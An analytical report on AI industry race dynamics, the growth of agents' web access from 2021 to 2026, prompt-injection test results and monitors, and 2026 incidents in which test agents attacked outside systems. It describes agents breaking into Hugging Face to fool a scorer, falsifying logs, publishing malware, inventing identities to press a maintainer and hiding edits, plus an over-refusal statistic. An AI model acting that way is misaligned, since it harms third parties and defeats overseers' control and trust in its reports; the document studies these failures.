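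The two-firm example shows why this matters even if the race ends. At the start, both firms would have welcomed a binding agreement to restrict access, because it would have raised each firm's earnings from 30 to 50. Suppose that a few years later each has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, and going back would cost it 25. The agreement would now leave each firm with 25 in its first year, less than the 30 it earns without the agreement, so a firm that considered only that year would refuse it.

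Hendrycks and colleagues predict this but do not measure how far it has gone. Some firms will surely drop agents that prove more trouble than they are worth. The advice Hendrycks and colleagues give also illustrates the pressure, because in the same paper they call AI-enabled weapons, and the careful use of AI in command and control, increasingly essential to military strength. They want people to keep meaningful control over these systems, but they don't suggest that a state can protect itself by not using them.

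### What the AI companies did in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that trillions of dollars a year are at stake in AI, and that it is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very hard to restrain. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his essay in January.

A month later, in February 2026, his own company, Anthropic, dropped an unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which lists safeguards the company must add as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts for teams that know each other's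 capability, where the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. The pledge concerned development rather than access, but the change shows how a company can drop a promise it made alone when its rivals make no such promise.

In September the proposals were for companies to slow down together. Employees in the industry had signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, linked to it and set out a three-step plan. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether it followed its own safety practices. Some banking regulators already place supervisors inside banks in this way. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with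 authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Amodei proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that test agents had attacked outside systems that summer.

The first step would not change the payoffs in the two-firm example, but it would make the second step possible, because a company is more likely to keep to an agreed limit if someone it trusts can see that its rivals are keeping to it too. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

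Amodei's rivals responded quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing and promised to admit independent evaluators as well, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases comes closer to limiting access than anything in the three steps, which mostly concern how fast models improve rather than what companies connect them to. OpenAI also paused some training after its own incidents that summer.

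Governments were less receptive to the proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article, that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei gave some support to this reading because he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, as The Indian Express explains in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. His third step therefore asks China to cooperate while its suppliers stop selling it this technology.

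On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the arrangement. The signatories left open whether any of this should become law.

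The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It creates no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The heads of Microsoft and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

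In the part of the accord that does deal with access, the companies promised to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. This covers only access that a model takes without permission. A company breaks no promise in the accord if it deliberately gives its agents a payment card or connects them to a weapon. In the two-firm example, the accord adds no charge for granting access, so the firms would still grant it unless they feared embarrassment.

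Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He accepts Amodei's account of a race to the bottom and attributes it to competition among a few companies for customers and investors, with little to restrain them. He argues that regulation changes what the market rewards, and that Anthropic is a poor choice of referee because it is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

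Amodei has since moved some way towards legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pace the most advanced models. Unlike the accord, a law could bind companies that would never volunteer. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

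### How strong the pressure really is

Some critics think that talk of a race is partly rhetoric, and that the people who say they have no choice have more choice than they admit. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, calls it childish to suppose that good countries must race autocratic ones, and complains that Amodei overlooks what the United Nations could do with American support. The post asserts these points more than it demonstrates them. More usefully, Alberto judges that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the field and that China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down.

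In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader whose advantage is at least as large as its enmity takes full precautions. If he is right, then, competition with China would give American companies little reason to cut corners. Competition with each other would still give them plenty of reason, so the national race would be partly an excuse. But the belief that there is a race could still be dangerous. Patell and Guest note that foreign governments may react to what they believe about American AI, even if the decisive advantage they fear turns out to be technically impossible.

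Another reply, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", is that caution can win business. He says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of a responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies almost always then take more interest in the practice. If so, a letter from employees puts market pressure on a company as well as expressing an opinion. He claims only that something similar sometimes happens with customers.

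Restricting access could become the better choice if enough customers preferred the cautious product. In the original two-firm example, a firm that grants access alone takes 70. If customer preference held that figure below 60, each firm would do better to restrict access whatever its rival did. This preference would have to cancel more than half of the sales that a firm would otherwise gain by granting wide access. That might happen among hospitals or banks, which suffer directly when an agent goes wrong. It seems less likely among shoppers who want a cheap ticket and cannot inspect the software, and customer preference does not protect outsiders who never chose a product.

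Amodei offers no figures for any of this, and he is describing his own company. He also concedes that a leading company has more power to get others to improve, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi, a blogger who follows AI closely, takes up this point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that by racing towards more powerful AI, Anthropic induces others to race as well as to copy its precautions, which he considers far from adequate. He also suspects that applicants praise the company's practices partly because they want the job.

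States may have more room for restraint than Hendrycks and colleagues allow. Their proposal relies on deterrence, with each power threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. Patell and Guest instead consider how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could make public commitments that would be embarrassing to break, or take steps that made such a threat difficult or impossible to carry out. They argue that this would serve American interests by lowering the risk that a frightened adversary attacks first. They note that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

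They acknowledge that the gains from breaking such a promise might far exceed any damage to a country's reputation, and that voters may not punish a leader who deceives a foreign adversary. Governments also change, so even a sincere promise may no longer bind anyone five years later. Restraint becomes more feasible if adversaries are unsure what AI can do or what the United States intends, because some reassurance may then be enough for them to decide against a war.

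The promise Patell and Guest describe concerns how a state uses its power, so a state could keep it while filling its army with autonomous weapons. A promise to limit AI systems' access would be easier to keep in one respect, because a government would gain less by breaking it. But it would be harder to verify, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn the first into the second overnight.

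## Internet access in commercial products, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 OpenAI built a research system that could search the web and follow links but could not fill in forms. By the summer of 2025 it was selling an agent that could fill in forms and make payments with the user's approval. Developers relaxed the limits over several products, usually while adding new safeguards, and programmers outside the big companies sometimes relaxed them faster. Auto-GPT and OpenClaw in the table are open-source programs that people run and configure themselves, so no company set the terms of their internet access.

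| Date and system | What it could do on the web | What needed approval | Risk the company named at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021, WebGPT | Search with Bing, follow links, quote pages | Nothing, as it could not submit anything | Side effects of browsing, rated very low |
| March 2023, ChatGPT plugins | Fetch pages; use partners' services | The user chose which plugins to switch on | Prompt injection, fraudulent email, spam |
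| 2023, Auto-GPT | Use online services; run its own programs if given a server | Up to the user | – |
| October 2024, Claude computer use | Click and type on an ordinary computer | Left to developers, with advice to keep a human in the loop for sensitive uses | Prompt injection, deliberate misuse |
| January 2025, Operator | Fill in forms, order and book in a remote browser | Purchases, emails, deletions | Harmful requests, mistakes, prompt injection |
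| July 2025, ChatGPT agent | The same, plus connected accounts and a restricted terminal | Purchases, emails, changes to permissions | The same, with injection possibly more harmful |
| Early 2026, OpenClaw | Whatever its user connected | Up to the user | – |

### Fetching pages

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what it found. The model could use only a short list of commands, such as running a search, clicking a link or scrolling down. The software around the model ignored anything else and, in the tests, stopped the browsing after 100 actions.

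The WebGPT paper has a short section on the risks of live web access. Its example is a model that edits Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. If a model happened to do this during training and got a better score, further training would probably reinforce it. Nakano and colleagues thought the actual risk was very low, because WebGPT had no command for editing a page and seemed far too weak to find a way around that. But they added that the "burden of proof of safety" for web access should rise as models become more capable, even if a model has that access only during training. They suggested tripwire tests to detect early on whether a model is exploiting its access. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that merely following a link can have side effects, and said it was working on internal safeguards.

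In March 2023 OpenAI began to connect ChatGPT to outside services such as Expedia, Instacart and Slack. Its own browsing plugin was still similar to WebGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the plugin sent only GET requests, the kind a browser uses to fetch a page, and could not submit forms. Code that ChatGPT wrote ran on a machine without internet access. The partners' plugins were the bigger change because they let ChatGPT take "safe, constrained actions" at a user's request. OpenAI mentioned booking flights and ordering food as possible uses.

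OpenAI's testers found that plugins released without safeguards could send spam and fraudulent emails, carry out sophisticated prompt injection and get around safety restrictions. OpenAI cited these findings as one reason to start with a small group of users. It also said that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out and that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas, the kind of pressure described in the last section. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI released live browsing in June, quickly withdrew it, and brought it back about three months later for some paying customers.

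A 2023 New York Times article, which also ran in the Oman Observer as *How could AI destroy humanity?*, described Auto-GPT, a program that kept looking for ways to reach a goal set by its user, such as "make some money". With access to a server, it could run code it had written. In practice, systems of this kind tended to get stuck in endless loops. Nakano and colleagues had relied on a narrow set of commands and a weak model for protection, and Auto-GPT had only the weak model.

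### Clicking and typing

In October 2024, Anthropic released a product that let its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model operate an ordinary computer instead of being limited to a narrow set of commands. Software sent the model screenshots, and the model's output moved the cursor and typed. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, it scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks on which people generally score 70–75%. While staff were recording a demonstration, Claude accidentally stopped the recording and lost the footage.

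Anthropic warned that text on the screen might contain prompt injections, and left most precautions to developers using the model. Willison (2024) quotes its advice to run Claude on a separate virtual machine, keep sensitive data away from it, restrict it to the websites it needs and keep a human in the loop for sensitive uses. Anthropic itself set up systems to steer Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites. It also gave the model no internet access during training, which was stricter than OpenAI's approach with WebGPT.

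Anthropic released computer use because it thought future models might be dangerous enough to need much stronger safeguards. It judged that adding the skill while the stakes were low was probably better than first giving it to a riskier model. Nakano and colleagues had also expected riskier models, but they concluded that developers should provide stronger evidence of safety before giving more capable models access. A company could follow both principles by releasing the feature early and then withholding it from each new model until it had enough evidence, but this is hard to do once customers rely on the feature.

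OpenAI's Operator, which followed in January 2025, worked in a remote browser and could order groceries or buy event tickets. The *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the product's risks and tests, describes a test in which the model made 13 errors on 100 typical tasks with no safeguards in place. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

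OpenAI's main safeguard was to train the model to ask before it sent an email or completed a purchase. The company estimated that these confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a larger test of 607 tasks, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. Users typed in their own passwords and payment details, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator research preview*. On sensitive sites such as email, a feature called watch mode paused Operator if the user left the page. OpenAI also trained Operator to refuse bank transactions and share trading.

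This caution made Operator less useful. In a standard test of whether a model refuses requests it should accept, Operator refused 45% of them, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. A company whose product refuses this often has a commercial reason to loosen its limits even if no competitor does.

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined Operator's browser with a terminal for running code and links to accounts such as Google Drive. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested, among other tasks, having it plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists several limits at launch. The terminal could send only GET requests, to download images and certain datasets. Watch mode remained, and OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory so that attackers could not use the agent to steal data from it. OpenAI said it might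 revisit each of these limits. In tests, the agent asked for approval before every financial transaction, but it refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 98% for the version of Operator built on OpenAI's o3 model.

The later launch documents contain far more testing than the WebGPT paper, which gave web access three paragraphs, so OpenAI did accept a heavier burden of proof. But the tests support a weaker claim. Nakano and colleagues could argue that WebGPT had almost no way to do harm, because it had no command for submitting a form. ChatGPT agent could submit forms, and OpenAI relied mostly on training and monitoring, rather than hard limits, to make it ask first.

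Websites also lost some protection. OpenAI's 2023 browsing plugin obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone. By the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that agents acting for a user often ignored these files. The developer of one agent, Browser Use, advertised that it could get past systems that block bots. ChatGPT agent, however, signed its requests so that websites could verify where they came from.

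### How often prompt injection works

Developers measure an agent's vulnerability to prompt injection by planting hostile instructions where the agent will read them and counting how often it follows them. The table gives the clearest published rates before and after safeguards. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from its February 2026 system card, as reported by VentureBeat. Both companies have released newer models since.

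| Test | Success rate without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, 31 scenarios | 62% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, one attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The table can't be used to rank the two companies. OpenAI chose its 31 scenarios because they had worked at some point against older versions of its model, so the 23% rate doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would suffer an attack. Instructions alone lowered the model's rate from 62% to 47%, and the finished model's rate was 23%. OpenAI reviewed the remaining cases by hand and considered only one of them truly concerning.

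Operator also had a separate monitor that watched the screen and paused the agent when it detected a possible attack. The monitor caught all but one of 77 attempts by testers and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens. At that rate, a user whose tasks each took 50 screens would see a false alarm about once every six tasks. This ratio is much better than in the earlier example of human reviewers, but real attackers can adapt to a monitor, and the test used a fixed set of attempts.

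The same Claude model that resisted every attack in the coding environment was often vulnerable when it operated a screen. Repeated attempts raised the attacker's success rate, but more slowly than if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, in which case the rate would reach 78.6% after about eight attempts rather than 200. The slower rise suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others. The safeguards reduced the final rate by only about a quarter. An attacker who can reach many agents, or the same agent many times, does not need a high success rate on the first try.

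Newer models can do worse than older ones on some measures. OpenAI tested how well ChatGPT agent's model resisted attempts to steal data through the visual browser, without the product's other defences. The model resisted 78% of attempts to take data already in the conversation and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data, compared with 80% and 75% for the o3 version of Operator. ChatGPT agent's model was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions, scoring 95% against Operator's 89%.

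The difference between simple and tool-based attacks persisted in 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly through the chat, but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content. In September, OpenAI described its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol and significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. This comparison doesn't show how many attacks still succeed, which a customer needs to know before connecting an email account.

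### Access that users grant themselves

A company's limits on its own agent do not apply to people who build or install a different one. Many more people saw this in early 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, than had seen it with Auto-GPT in 2023. Staufer and colleagues write that OpenClaw was among the agents that arguably raised attention and concern to new levels. Users can connect such a program to any account they have a password for, including accounts that OpenAI or Anthropic would keep their own agents away from.

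A user who runs Operator's model through an independent harness loses some of Operator's safeguards. The model's training to refuse certain tasks and to ignore planted instructions mostly remains. Watch mode, the injection monitor and the list of blocked websites run in OpenAI's software, so the harness lacks them unless its programmer writes replacements. The user may also be the only person who knows what the agent can reach, which makes it hard for an employer or a bank to notice the risk.

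Open-source programs are not unusual in this market. Seven of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied had a publicly available framework or harness. Businesses can also widen access through commercial tools for building agents. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer safeguards as optional modules. HubSpot's tool requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

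This weakens the case for relying on company policy alone, but company policy still has some use because most people keep a product's default settings. An enthusiast who connects an experimental agent to their own inbox bears at least part of the risk themselves, though the people who write to that inbox have not agreed to it.

### What developers disclose

People comparing agents before granting them access will often find little public safety information. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents, including safeguards, isolation from other systems, outside testing and known incidents. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. The share of missing entries was 66% for business agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products.

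For 25 of the agents, the developers disclosed no internal safety test results, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had system cards about the agent itself. Evaluating the agent as well as the underlying model matters because a model can pass its tests as a chatbot and still follow instructions on a hostile web page once it has a browser. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight categories, while Manus AI and Kimi's OK Computer each had information in one.

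Staufer said in Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026) that agents released over the previous year were much more autonomous but did not come with more information about their safety. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* called disclosure "dangerously lagging".

An empty entry does not prove that a safeguard is missing, because a developer may run tests that it never publishes. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. Patchy disclosure also puts companies that publish their results at a disadvantage. Anthropic's 57.1% looks alarming next to a competitor that publishes nothing, although the competitor's rate could be higher.

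### The case for gradual release

Developers can reasonably say that they released their web-browsing agents in stages. OpenAI gave Operator to a small group first, and Anthropic limited its Claude extension for Chrome to 1,000 subscribers because of security concerns, according to *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. A fault does less damage when fewer people are using the product.

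Real use may also reveal faults that testers miss. OpenAI told Operator's outside testers to avoid tasks that could cause real harm, and acknowledged that their findings might not capture the worst cases. Repairs can be quick, as when a testing session before launch turned up new attacks and OpenAI raised its monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. But that is better evidence for thorough testing than for early release. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to find weaknesses in its browser agent after release, so that the company can patch them before criminals use them.

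The companies also kept requiring approval for some of the most important actions. OpenAI kept confirmations, watch mode and the injection monitor when it moved Operator to the o3 model in 2025. Briefly's *Claude Code can now take over your computer to complete tasks* reports that Anthropic put investment and trading apps off limits by default when it let Claude Code control a user's computer. Anthropic also warned that its safeguards were "not absolute".

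The argument for gradual release is stronger if bad results can stop the expansion. OpenAI's withdrawal of browsing in 2023 shows that a company can step back. But when OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it might revisit its limits on ChatGPT agent, it did not state alongside any limit what test result would justify lifting it. Anthropic's argument for starting early also depends on solving the problems before the stakes rise. Sixteen months after Anthropic released computer use, the company's own tests found that a persistent attacker could still get past the safeguards more than half the time.

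## Test agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents it had deliberately kept off the internet had got online anyway and broken into another company's systems. Two other organisations then disclosed attacks by agents they were testing, but in those cases the internet connection was already open. An operator that regrets granting access can grant less next time, but if its agents obtain access it withheld, it has to find out why its limits failed.

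All three organisations were testing how well AI models can hack. Developers run such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. To measure its full ability, they often switch off protections such as classifiers, filters that block hacking attempts. Safety then depends on keeping the test away from real targets.

| Who ran the test | Internet access | Safeguards missing during the test | Who noticed first |
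|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Withheld, but the agents obtained it | Classifiers, other product controls, monitoring of the models' reasoning | The victim, Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, from April | Open through a misconfiguration | Classifiers and monitoring | Anthropic, when it reviewed old logs |
| UK AI Security Institute, July | Open by design | Classifiers | The institute's security team |

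### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of these tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Many were probably impossible. The test's creators estimate that nobody can break into 30–40% of the targets in the intended way, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

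From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It intended to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but both kinds of isolation failed. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active.

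On 9 July, agents took over a workspace that somebody else was renting from Modal, a cloud computing company. The next day they looked for a way into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Early on 11 July, one agent extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, and more than 90% of them quickly took part.

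The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. OpenAI reports that the agents obtained some private data and the credentials for Hugging Face's messaging system, and copied private test data into a dataset that anyone could read. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company had to rebuild the affected machines but found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

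Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI software that sorts security alerts. It shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. When its staff tried to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards, which could not distinguish defenders from attackers, blocked the requests. The staff used a freely downloadable model, GLM-5.2, instead.

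OpenAI noticed nothing until a security alert on 19 July. By then, its agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a group of research computers. The company connected this activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day.

### Why the agents did it

Hugging Face first thought that the agents had attacked it to steal the test's answers, according to a reconstruction quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flags. But some had found the published paper on ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw. Using that flaw is impossible if it doesn't let anyone in. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn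 how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The attack gained the agents nothing, because they could have submitted their flags and received full marks without it.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were allowed to exploit only the intended flaw and were told that any other approach would fail. In the reasoning they wrote out before acting, many agents said the attack was outside their task or wrong. They joined anyway, partly because the group's research seemed useful and partly because they tended to help other agents. Others refused, and OpenAI describes some that left the message board on ethical grounds and some that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

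The attack is therefore a case of misalignment, even if no agent had an agenda of its own. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack the software it had given them. But training had rewarded high scores, and the agents attacked someone else's systems to get one, much as the program in the boat race gave up racing to collect points.

Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 logs and found that at least 96 contained false entries, which agents had made while testing ways to fool the scorer. The false entries they found were small and obvious, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise agents by reading their logs afterwards.

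The three investigators' account also has limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public details from their report. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on that model, and the rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigators warn that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Hugging Face and OpenAI each reconstructed the events from their own records, so the scale of the attack is better established than why the agents carried it out.

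### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at three organisations. The tests ran partly on the systems of an outside company, Irregular. A misunderstanding between the two companies left machines that should have been sealed off connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access.

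The most serious damage came from four runs of Claude Opus 4.7. The made-up company it was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company's website, so the model attacked the real company. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site where programmers download code. It needed an email address to open an account there. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number to register one, but failed, and then found a free email provider. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's network. Early on, the model had written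 that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that everything around it was staged.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three cases by the next day, and told the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That description is fair insofar as the models had false information about where they were. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising a real company, and Anthropic concedes that it does not want a model to go to the lengths Mythos 5 did.

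### The UK institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access because they needed to download tools and it wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

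In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code. Agents also left instructions and accounts online that agents in later runs found and used.

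AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. The institute has found no evidence of harm, but says that in several cases avoiding harm depended on people being alert rather than on any technical barrier. The agents had misused access that AISI gave them, and none had escaped.

The test was partly to blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible unless the agent exceeded its limits. The institute also had not told the agents what they must not do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of the technical report. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

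Unsanctioned actions occurred in about one in 12 of AISI's runs, whereas Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500 of its own. But AISI counted attempts that failed, on two difficult tests with an open connection, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins across a large and varied set of runs. Neither figure measures how often an agent in ordinary use would attack a stranger's system.

### Bad security or misaligned agents

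For the Associated Press article *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Ortutay (2026) interviewed several researchers who reject talk of "rogue AI". Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, says that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that their isolation was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, calls the Hugging Face attack negligence. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, which is hard to reconcile with the suspicion of others, reported by Pinsent Masons, that it was a publicity stunt.

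Much of the evidence on security supports Misra. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many models in training, but not in these tests. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. Anthropic likewise says its product safeguards would have blocked what its models did. These are the companies' own estimates, made with hindsight, and OpenAI had adjusted its monitoring to catch this kind of behaviour.

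AISI's agents, though, already had permission to use the internet and attacked others without breaking out of anything, so poor isolation cannot be the whole explanation. Their case shows why some researchers told Axios that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). METR had already recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

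Misra also seems to be right about training. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing forbidden parts of the system became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that the training reinforced them. OpenAI had also trained models to work in teams, and it thinks this habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. A model trained to do something its developers never wanted is still misaligned, so the training explains the problem but is not a reason to dismiss it. It does suggest that better training can help. The Anthropic model that stopped on its own was also the newest of the three, although Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

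If poor security was the main cause, incidents should become rare once companies have repaired their test systems. If the main cause was the models' training, agents should keep finding new routes out or misusing the access they have. On 20 September, after OpenAI had spent weeks tightening its controls, an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This is some evidence against the view that security was the only problem, but the new controls may still have been too weak, and one incident can't settle the question.

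### Amodei's forecast

In his September essay on pacing AI development, Dario Amodei concluded from the Hugging Face attack that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, which quotes the passage, says he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

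John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that a takeover is unlikely anytime soon. The best models need enormous data centres, so few places could run a copy that had escaped. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of new technologies, thinks that an agent might instead rent computing power from a cloud company that didn't know what it was hosting. The developer then couldn't switch it off.

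Thickstun's objection works well against a model that copies itself from place to place, but a botnet doesn't need a copy of the model on every machine. In July, the models ran on OpenAI's computers while their commands ran on other people's. Such an attacker can spread widely but still depends on the data centre where it started. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the attack dwindled. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents stopped, but suspect that some outside process ended them.

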